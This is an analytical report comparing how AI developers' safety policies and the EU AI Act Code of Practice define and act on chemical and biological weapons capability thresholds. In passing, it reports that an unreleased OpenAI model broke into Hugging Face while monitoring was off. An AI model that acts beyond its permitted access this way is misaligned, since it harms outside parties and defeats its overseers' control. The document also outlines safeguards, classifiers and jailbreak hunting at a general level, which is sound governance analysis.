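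Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, effective 26 May 2026, introduced the language of substitution. The only reason Anthropic gives in the changelog is "to better track the threat model of concern", but it spends a full paragraph there explaining a July revision to its threshold for automated AI research. The changelog doesn't explain the effect of the chem-bio revision, which raised the threshold in some respects and lowered it in others.

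The threshold now requires more substantial help from the model. Under the February wording, a model that saved an expert team two years of work would probably have counted as significant help. Under the current wording, the model must replace the rare specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit, so doing nine-tenths of that specialist's job would not count if the team still had to find one for the rest. The team must also be able to complete the whole process, from design and validation to formulation and dissemination, so a dramatic advance at one stage would not be enough.

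The threshold now requires less extreme harm. The February version covered only weapons far worse than COVID-19, which killed millions. It excluded a model that could help a team build a weapon as deadly as COVID-19, an exclusion that is hard to defend. The current wording covers such a weapon.

Other changes are harder to place on a scale. Anthropic dropped the reference to obtaining a weapon, so the definition no longer covers buying or stealing a novel agent. It also fits poorly with a state programme that already employs world-leading specialists, since the programme has no need to recruit the experts the model would replace. The explicit 2023 baseline, however, is a clear improvement because it rules out year-by-year comparisons, which the Frontier Model Forum noted in 2025 can hide a large total increase.

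The argument for the revision is that it ties the threshold to an identifiable bottleneck. Even a good literature search gives a team of experts "significant help", and a threshold that every capable model crosses would do little to distinguish between models. If Anthropic is right that such attacks are prevented by a lack of knowledge that only a few hundred people have, it makes sense to set the threshold at the point where a model can replace those people. But the whole definition depends on this claim, and the policy gives no evidence for it. If teams fail for lack of time or staff rather than one brilliant specialist, a model could raise the risk a great deal while staying below CB-2.

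### Google DeepMind's critical capability level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centers on critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. The company published the current version, 3.1, on 17 April 2026 and lists three earlier versions, from May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025.

Version 3.0, from September 2025, has one level for CBRN weapons, "CBRN uplift 1". A model reaches this level if the uplift it gives to actors with low to medium resources, in reference-class scenarios, results in additional expected harm at severe scale. Reference-class scenarios are standard cases of attack that the company uses for comparison. Google DeepMind (2025) said when announcing this version that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the critical threats that call for the strictest governance.

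This definition differs fundamentally from OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It classifies people by resources rather than education, so an unemployed virologist and a biology student who each have a rented garage fall into the same group. It does not distinguish known from novel weapons or specify a baseline year. It also measures expected harm, which usually means the probability of an outcome multiplied by its severity, so a small increase in the chance of a huge disaster can count as much as a large increase in the chance of a smaller one.

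Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added tracked capability levels, which are lower than the critical capability levels, in certain domains. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported that CBRN is one of these domains. The tracked levels resemble the buffer thresholds that the British government recommended in 2023. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the tracked levels as an improvement and notes that version 3.1 was the only version Google DeepMind released without a press announcement.

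### Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large American developers published shorter definitions in 2025. Amazon's, from February, is the most demanding. A model crosses Amazon's threshold if it provides expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-specialist reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon, with material uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools. The word "reliably" sets a high bar, and because the baseline is whatever is public at the time, the threshold becomes harder to cross as public tools, including other companies' models, improve.

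Meta's framework, also from February 2025, starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the scenarios that could produce them. Its top level applies if a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of those scenarios, and the level below it applies if the model gives significant uplift without enabling the whole scenario. OpenAI says Meta's framework informed its own criteria for choosing which risks to track. The word "uniquely" creates a difficulty, because if two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model is unique. The 2023 White House commitments have a similar difficulty because they cover only models more powerful than the current frontier.

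Under its policy from the same month, Microsoft tracks whether a model gives significant capability uplift to someone seeking to develop and deploy a CBRN weapon, and rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical.

Unlike the other companies' policies, xAI's policy of August 2025 relies on a limit on how the product behaves with its safeguards on. The company will deploy a system if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, which are requests that xAI's rules tell the model to refuse. A capability threshold would instead concern what the model could do without those safeguards.

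A highly capable model passes xAI's limit if it refuses 97% of restricted requests, while a weak model that answers them all fails, even if its answers are useless. The result also depends on the questions in the test set, because blunt requests are easier to refuse than ones that look like ordinary research. A model just under the limit would still answer almost 50 of every 1,000 restricted requests, and even with such a low average, one of those answers could supply a missing step in a weapons project.

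Unlike everything else in this section, the limit is a number, so an outsider with the same questions and access to the product could check it.

### The definitions side by side

| Threshold | Who gets help | How much help | Weapon | Harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | People with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" assistance that enables them to create a threat | Known | Not in the definition; thousands of casualties elsewhere in the policy | Tools of 2021 |
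| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Enables development, or completes the work itself | Novel; also regulated biological agents if the model works alone | Comparable to the CDC's most dangerous class | Not stated |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | "Significantly" helps them make or obtain, and deploy | Known | "Catastrophic", without a number | Not stated |
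| Anthropic CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replaces a world-leading specialist | Novel | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift 1 (version 3.0) | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in reference-class scenarios | Either | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Not stated |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Non-specialists | Lets them "reliably" produce and deploy | Either | Not stated | Public research and tools |

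The two dated baselines differ more than their dates suggest. The public had no capable chatbot in 2021 but had GPT-4 by the end of 2023. OpenAI therefore counts whatever GPT-4 could teach a novice as part of the uplift, while Anthropic subtracts it. The difference is probably small for novel weapons, since the early studies that Peppin and colleagues reviewed found no significant benefit from the models of that period, even for simpler planning. It would matter more for CB-1, which concerns novices, but Anthropic gives no baseline date for that threshold.

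Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a threshold that directly covers a trained scientist who wants to make a known weapon. Their lower levels concern people with a basic background, and their upper levels concern novel threats, although OpenAI's also covers fully automated work. OpenAI places "minor uplift" to experts in its lowest tier and does not mention major uplift to experts working with known agents. A model good enough to help a trained scientist would probably help novices too, and so reach the lower threshold. But it might not, because a model whose advice is right most of the time may be more useful to someone who can recognise its mistakes. Google DeepMind groups people by resources, so its policy covers a trained scientist who is not well funded.

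### One result under three policies

Suppose a developer runs a trial in which people with basic scientific training attempt a harmless laboratory task that stands in for part of a weapons project. With today's internet alone, 10% succeed, and adding the model raises that to 20%. Trained scientists do equally well with and without the model. This invented example assumes the groups are large enough to rule out chance.

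The model does not reach CB-2. A team of recent PhDs gains nothing from it, so it cannot be replacing a specialist they lack. It also does not meet the part of OpenAI's Critical definition that concerns experts. The trial cannot show whether the model meets the automated part, because it measured people's performance and not what the model could do when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI would need a separate test for that.

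The lower thresholds are harder to apply. For OpenAI's High level, the participants match the people it describes, but the study compares the model with today's internet instead of the threshold's baseline, the tools of 2021. The gap might be wider against those older tools. The word "enables" can also be read two ways. Four out of five participants still failed with the model's help, so it did not enable most of them to succeed. But it doubled the number who did, and a security official would care more about that than about the average participant. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, so it would probably class this model as High as a precaution, without having established that the model meets the threshold.

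A doubled success rate in the trial does not establish significant help under Anthropic's CB-1, because the threshold covers the whole path to deployment and the trial covered one task. Suppose a project has four stages, as in the earlier illustration, and a novice has a one-in-ten chance at each. If the model doubles the chance at only one stage, overall success rises from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000. If it doubles the chance at every stage, overall success rises 16-fold, to one in 625. The trial can't show which of these is closer to the truth. Anthropic would also have to judge whether the weapon had catastrophic potential, which no laboratory exercise can settle. The policy contains no rule for how to treat a doubled success rate.

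Applying Google DeepMind's definition requires still more information, because expected harm depends on how many people attempt an attack. Suppose five groups with modest resources attempt one in a decade, and each success would cause 1,000 casualties. The same trial result would then mean that the model raises expected casualties from 500 to 1,000 if the task represents the entire project, but from 0.5 to 1 if it represents one of four equally difficult stages. Even with the higher figure, it is still unclear whether the model meets the definition until the company decides how much harm counts as severe.

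Amazon's threshold is easier to apply here. The model falls below it because a one-in-five success rate on part of the task is not reliable production of a weapon. The trial can't be used to check xAI's limit because it did not measure how often the model answers restricted questions. The same result could therefore lead one company to classify a model as high-risk and another to clear it, even if both follow their own policies correctly.

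### Vague words and lines that go out of date

Critics object that these definitions are vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat or enabling all of them. In a population of one million people with the relevant background, that would be 100 people or a million. "Meaningful", "significantly" and "severe scale" are similarly open to interpretation. The company that wants to release the model decides what these terms mean, and it can do so after seeing the test results.

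A related complaint in the commentary on Google DeepMind's version 3.1 is that the framework relies on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders. In its governance framework, OpenAI openly describes the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

The companies defend their policies by arguing that precise thresholds go out of date. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, it stopped tying thresholds to tests chosen in advance, on the grounds that such tests may miss new risks or be triggered well before a model is dangerous. It also dropped a rule requiring a sixfold buffer between current models and a capability threshold, saying the science could not support such an exact figure. In its 2026 versions, it adds that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model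 has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's experience with a different threshold supports the argument. In February 2026 it proposed a fairly exact test for automated AI research, which was whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. The company revised that test in April and again in July, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A chem-bio threshold defined as a passing score on a particular exam would probably have worked no better, because models have improved so quickly at exams.

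OpenAI's use of a number shows another weakness of precise lines, which is that a model can fall on either side depending on how the test is scored. For one test of biological risk knowledge, OpenAI treats a score of 80% as an indication of High capability. The biology model it released in October 2026 scored 78.3% when OpenAI counted only correct answers, according to Infobae, and 85.0% when it counted every refusal as correct, to allow for knowledge that safety training might have hidden. The exact threshold still left OpenAI with a judgment to make, but it used the more cautious score and publishes enough for readers to see the difference.

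The defence is persuasive for tests but much less so for definitions. A policy can leave the choice of test open and still state what share of novices its threshold refers to, how many casualties count as severe and which year's tools form the baseline. These details don't go out of date when a new model appears. Anthropic showed this was possible in May 2026, when it put a budget, a pool of specialists, a baseline year and a comparison with COVID-19 into CB-2. It could do the same for CB-1. OpenAI has had a baseline year in its High definition since 2025, and could add the share of novices in its rewrite.

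Vague thresholds matter less if a company can correct its mistakes before they lead to serious harm. The commentary on OpenAI's policy regards chem-bio misuse as relatively low-stakes for models that a company runs on its own servers, because small cases of misuse will probably come to light before large ones, and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument is stronger for chemical weapons than for a contagious pathogen, where the first serious case may already be large. It does not apply to published or stolen weights, which nobody can withdraw.

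Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and concludes that the best remedy is probably for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. No third party has that authority yet, so each company interprets its own threshold.

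## How company policies turn test results into decisions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow the same broad sequence. Something triggers a round of testing, staff write up the results, a small group inside the company judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and senior managers decide what to do. If the model has crossed the threshold, or may have, the company adds safeguards. The policies differ most in what the company must delay until those safeguards are ready.

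### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, unless an earlier report on safeguards already deals with the risk. Covered deployments include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, any AI agent substantially more capable than earlier ones (even if only staff will use it), and any significant change to an existing model, such as publishing its weights. Smaller updates count only if they make the model unexpectedly better.

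The rule for models still in training is looser. OpenAI tests a version during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. Such forecasts can be wrong. In summer 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. That failure concerned hacking, but OpenAI relies on the same kind of forecast to decide whether to test early for biological risk.

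OpenAI starts testing with automated evaluations that are easy to repeat. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has reached either level, find that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

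The group also considers how sound the tests were, so a high score alone doesn't decide the outcome. But if no result crosses its indicative threshold, the group may clear the model with no further work. A danger that the automated tests miss may therefore never get a closer look.

If a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, matches each to specific safeguards, and gives evidence of how well those safeguards work. For misuse, OpenAI can argue that malicious users can't get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, more evidence or better safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation, so the group can't block a release on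 its own. A committee of the board oversees the process.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, safeguards for a model at the High capability level must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI releases it. Training can continue if security controls protect the weights. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework doesn't contain that standard, so when OpenAI wrote it, nobody knew how long such a halt would last.

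### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind sets the alert threshold for its early-warning evaluations below the critical capability level, so that it has time to respond before a model reaches that level. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to test models at every sixfold rise in effective compute (which combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods) and after every three months of further training on a finished model. Later versions replaced these intervals with a promise to test the most powerful models regularly.

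When a model reaches a critical level, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A governance body, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, must find the argument adequate before general release. For CBRN weapons, the rule applies only to external release, so training and internal use can continue while staff prepare the case.

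### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic has rewritten its procedure twice, in October 2024 and February 2026.

| Version | When Anthropic reassesses | What it must show | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, or every three months | Results on tests chosen in advance, with a sixfold safety buffer | It waits |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | Every fourfold rise, or six months of accumulated improvements after training | An affirmative case that the model is far enough from the threshold | It waits |
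| 3.0 to 3.4 (from February 2026) | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model | Its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risks | No general promise to wait |

Version 1 of Anthropic's policy tied the size of the buffer to the testing interval. Suppose a model trained with one unit of effective compute passes a test with a sixfold buffer. The dangerous ability should then not appear below six units. Anthropic would test again at four units, so it would have warning before the ability appeared.

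The buffer only works if testers can predict how ability grows with scale, and they couldn't. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer and that it relied on rough predictions instead. It also completed one round of testing three days late. Anthropic blamed the three-month testing interval for rushed work and doubled the interval to six months.

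Under version 1 of Anthropic's policy, a model that scored low enough on a fixed list of tests was considered below the threshold. Version 2 shifted the burden of proof to Anthropic, which had to argue that the model was not close to the threshold, using the best evidence available at the time. This kept outdated tests from deciding the result, but it gave outsiders less to check, because the strength of an argument is more open to dispute than whether a model reached a set score.

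The two versions had the same consequence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3 dropped that commitment in its general form.

### Anthropic's current procedure

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company weighs evidence mainly in its Risk Report, which covers every publicly available model and is published on a schedule rather than with each launch. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly" more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. Anthropic decides which models qualify, because the policy sets no test score or amount of compute as the threshold.

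A separate rule covers models that only Anthropic's staff use. It requires an analysis within 30 days of a finding that such a model poses much greater risks than earlier ones, but only if those risks concern sabotage by the model itself or automated research. A model with new and dangerous skill in biology could therefore be used inside the company for months without triggering the rule. This gap is reasonable for misuse by customers, who have no access to the model, but harder to defend for theft, because a stolen model is equally dangerous whether or not customers could use it.

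Anthropic's specialists draft the Risk Report, then collect criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The board and the trust need to approve the report only if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the marginal risk argument, which is that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

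### ASL-3, Anthropic's chem-bio safeguards

Anthropic calls its stronger set of safeguards AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. In October 2024 Anthropic outlined four layers of protection against misuse:

- Access controls match the safeguards to the user. A vetted organisation with a beneficial purpose can get some of them adjusted.
- Classifiers, which are separate AI models, screen requests and answers in real time, and can act before the model has finished answering.
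- Slower monitoring examines conversations afterwards. A small, cheap model could flag anything suspicious for a more capable one.
- Staff look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past the safeguards, and retrain the classifiers to block them.

ASL-3 also includes measures to protect the model's weights from theft. For example, Anthropic planned to make access to the weights temporary and to require several people to authorise it.

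Version 3.4 applies these protections to any model that reaches CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons. Anthropic promises to keep them at least as robust over time, although it says it can't guarantee results against attackers who keep adapting.

Anthropic recommends that the whole industry do more about models that reach CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, than it promises to do itself. It would extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, study the most worrying routes to a new weapon and share its findings with policymakers. In the same table, it recommends that all developers have safeguards that even well-resourced teams are unlikely to break reliably, and that they protect model weights at a level roughly equal to SL4, the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND.

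Anthropic has meanwhile worked on finding weaknesses faster. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records its February 2026 goal of developing an internal method that finds at least as many serious jailbreaks of its chem-bio classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report them. The company declared the goal met on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic assessed the result itself, and its description of the comparison mentions only biological weapons, although the goal also covered chemical ones.

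### What companies have decided about particular models

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with known weapons. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, and it ruled out the need for ASL-4. Opus 4 launched with the classifiers and tighter security, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed under the lighter ASL-2 safeguards.

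Eight days before that launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and version 2.2 excluded attacks by all sophisticated insiders and by any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic explains that the danger was many people getting unguarded access, and that a jailbreak that works on every kind of request was more likely to cause this than theft by one of a few employees. That is plausible for novice misuse, but the timing shows that a voluntary standard does little to constrain its author, who can change it a week before having to meet it.

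OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. It treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It trained the model to refuse dangerous dual-use requests, ran classifiers on all traffic and set up enforcement procedures for users who broke the rules. Because anyone with a paid subscription could use the product, OpenAI relied on what its framework calls robustness and monitoring.

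Google DeepMind's closest case came in August 2025, when the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that spends longer reasoning before it answers, had reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift 1. An alert means a model may be near the critical level and needs more assessment, so this was a weaker finding than OpenAI's, which triggered the full High safeguards.

OpenAI also classed its October 2026 biology model as High, but this model answers more risky queries, according to Infobae. OpenAI therefore can't rely as much on refusals. Under its framework, the case for releasing the model would have to rest more on who gets access and how closely the company monitors their use.

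### What a precautionary finding commits a company to

The decisions on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent were precautionary. A company that makes such a decision accepts the same safeguards as if it had proved that the model crossed the threshold. It doesn't concede that the model is dangerous or promise to withhold it once the safeguards are in place.

Requiring a company to rule out danger, rather than to prove it, changes which safeguards a model gets when test results are uncertain. Suppose staff think there is a 30% chance that a model could give a novice serious help with a weapon. The model would launch with ordinary safeguards if the policy required proof of danger, but with stronger ones if the company had to rule the danger out. The first rule could contribute to mass casualties if the model turned out to be dangerous, while the second would block some biologists' harmless questions if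 it turned out to be safe. Because the first mistake is so much worse, the precautionary rule is easy to justify at this level.

A company that can't rule out a risk has good reason to protect its own product, but that uncertainty is a poor argument for asking competitors to protect theirs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post that explains the February rewrite, says the company had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead, its biology results left it in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too, and such studies take so long that more powerful models appear before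 they end.

Precautionary findings also become less informative over time. Once a company can't rule out that one model has reached the lower threshold, it will rarely be able to rule this out for a more capable successor. The lower threshold stops distinguishing between new models, and its safeguards become routine. The important decisions then concern the upper threshold, where a precautionary finding is much more burdensome.

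OpenAI's model Astra provided the first real example, in cybersecurity, in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra on 7 August after tests suggested the model might be at the Critical level. Eleven days later, the work was still paused while OpenAI moved it to more secure systems. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was at that level, the company's first such finding, and announced stronger safeguards for the model's release.

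OpenAI therefore stopped on suspicion alone, as a precautionary policy requires. But it had said in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, and it announced the rewrite only after Astra had come close to that level. The stop lasted weeks and ended in plans for a release. A model that might be Critical in biology would raise different problems, because isolating it from the internet would limit what it could do by itself, but people could still act on its advice.

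OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, keeps that distinction. It describes containment during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse at public release. For chemical and biological risk, the decision to release still matters most.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that withholds a dangerous model can't stop a competitor from releasing a similar one. All three developers have made some allowance for this in their policies.

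OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its own requirements for a type of risk if another developer releases a High or Critical system of that type without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

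That last condition allows a large drop in protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts to get dangerous help and a rival's stop 20. OpenAI's could drop to 21 and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but it is easiest to meet when risk is already highest. If anyone can already get the same help elsewhere, weaker safeguards at OpenAI seem to add little risk. They would still add some, because the rival may later fix or withdraw its model, and not every attacker will know where to look.

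OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models in its ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI could therefore adjust what it counts as sufficient without announcing it, because it has to announce a change only when it uses the formal exception.

Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that some measures would do society little good unless the whole field adopted them, and that whether it adopted them itself might depend on what others did.

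Anthropic's change a year later attracted more attention because its earlier promise had been the clearest. The company argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company concludes that pausing alone could leave the world less safe than not pausing. It accepts that this situation had not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

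Some evidence suggests that safeguards can slow a company down. According to Constantin, the monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face breach adds about 20% to the computing cost. A competitor that skips this monitoring can spend that money on training. Anthropic also says that some of the protections it once envisaged for later models may be impossible for one company to achieve. It cites a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

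Anthropic replaced the old promise with two narrower commitments to delay. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until it matches them. In other cases, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause but does not commit to one.

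Neither commitment is likely to apply to chemical or biological weapons alone, because Anthropic defines "highly capable" by its threshold for automated AI research. A model could reach CB-2 years ahead of every competitor without triggering either commitment. Yet the argument about rivals fails in that case, since nobody else could supply the same help. Anthropic has given no reason for leaving this case out.

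Critics can also cite Anthropic's own record against its new policy. Anthropic says the old policy was a "forcing function" that led teams to build stronger safeguards because new models could not launch without them. The company did this on its own and at reasonable cost. The goals in its new roadmap are public but not binding, so they put less pressure on a team that is running late. Anthropic also credits its example with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies. If so, its withdrawal of a strict promise may encourage them to weaken theirs.

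In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, expects the change to influence other companies. Its main worry is that some will use it as an excuse to weaken their commitments. GovAI still concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, and it reserves judgment on whether the change will do more good than harm. This is fair to Anthropic's motives, but it doesn't answer the objection that the company could have kept the promise for chem-bio risks, where it had already shown that it could meet the requirements, and dropped it only where it could not.

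The withdrawal is also in tension with Anthropic's promise at Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it can't keep below its own threshold. Anthropic could reply that the pledge lets it set that threshold, but it no longer states plainly in its current policy when it would stop.

Anthropic's new policy is firmer on known weapons than the debate about it suggests. Anthropic says it expects to maintain its ASL-3 measures whatever other companies do, whereas OpenAI's exception could in principle allow it to lower its High safeguards. OpenAI makes the firmer commitment on novel weapons. It promises to halt development at Critical, subject to the same exception, while Anthropic promises wider safeguards and help for policymakers.

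Anthropic's chief executive has since moved towards supporting a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful systems first. But he says the industry must slow down enough to get through the present stage safely, and he proposes legislation that would include compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing. If no developer can reasonably wait while others continue, as the company argues, then the remedy is a rule that applies to all of them.

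## What the EU Code of Practice requires of chemical and biological testing

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for severe risks and reduce those risks, whatever their competitors do. The Act states this duty in a few lines. A 40-page chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, explains how a developer can meet it.

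### The law and the Code

*Article 55* of the Act, as published by RGPD, requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to carry out and document adversarial testing. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using the models, but the article doesn't name any weapon.

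The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition contains no figure for deaths or damage.

The law firm Steptoe explains that a model can enter this class in two ways. It can match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). Or the European Commission can designate it, sometimes after an alert from a panel of scientists. The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of the general threshold in President Biden's revoked executive order. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about twice the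 EU threshold.

Biological design tools mostly fall outside these rules. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video, according to Steptoe. A model that only designs proteins can't do any of these things, so it doesn't qualify, however much computing power its training used. The executive order had used the same threshold to cover biological models.

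The Code is voluntary, and its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, and signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty. Under *Article 55*(2), a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

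The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. By contrast, a developer that meets a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act on whatever the standard covers.

### Who signed

By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show compliance with the transparency and copyright duties another way. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model that the safety chapter covers.

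Soares (2026) noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta has not signed the Code. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is not on the Commission's list, and neither are the Korean, Emirati and Chinese companies that made the Seoul commitments.

Meta must still comply with Article 55 even though it stayed out of the Code. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission named CBRN incidents first among the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Meta therefore must address chemical and biological risk, but it can propose its own method, and the Commission must judge whether that method is good enough.

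### Why a signatory can't leave out chemical and biological risk

Under the Code, a signatory follows an open-ended process to identify systemic risks particular to its model, and it may conclude that some candidate risks don't apply. Regardless of the result, it must also include the four "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4, which are CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

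Samwald and colleagues define the CBRN risk as the risk of enabling "attacks or accidents". This includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors and significantly increasing the potential impact of weapons or materials, so the definition covers both of the fears that Sandbrink distinguished. The wording about barriers to entry is close to that of the 2023 White House commitments.

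The Code's definition is broader than the companies' thresholds. It covers the stages from design through acquisition and release to use, whereas OpenAI's High level covers only creating a threat. It also covers accidents, which none of the company thresholds mentions. A model that gave a careless but well-meaning researcher bad advice about containing a pathogen could fall under the Code while remaining well below every company's threshold.

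Once a risk is on the list, the signatory has to take it through a fixed sequence:

1. Write scenarios in which the model contributes to a chemical or biological attack or accident.
2. Gather information that doesn't depend on the model, for example from scientific literature, past incidents and expert interviews.
3. Evaluate the model, including some open-ended testing to find unexpected abilities.
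4. Trace how the harm could happen, and estimate its probability and severity.
5. Compare the result with risk tiers set in advance, with a safety margin.
6. Go ahead with development, release or use only if the risk is acceptable.

The rules for the fifth step are stricter for CBRN than for most risks. CBRN is a specified risk, so a company must use tiers for it, whereas for a risk the company found itself, it may use another measure if tiers don't suit. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached.

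The Code allows a tier to take a model's tendencies into account only in addition to its capabilities. A limit on answers to restricted questions, like the one in xAI's August 2025 policy, would therefore not be enough. xAI needs a tier that describes what the model could do without its safeguards.

A company must always define a tier that its models have not reached, so that it can't run out of thresholds. If a developer has two chem-bio tiers and its new model reaches the upper one, the developer must describe a more dangerous tier. It can't classify every later model as "top tier" and stop measuring. The company must also estimate when it expects a model to exceed the highest tier that any of its models has reached, and give its assumptions.

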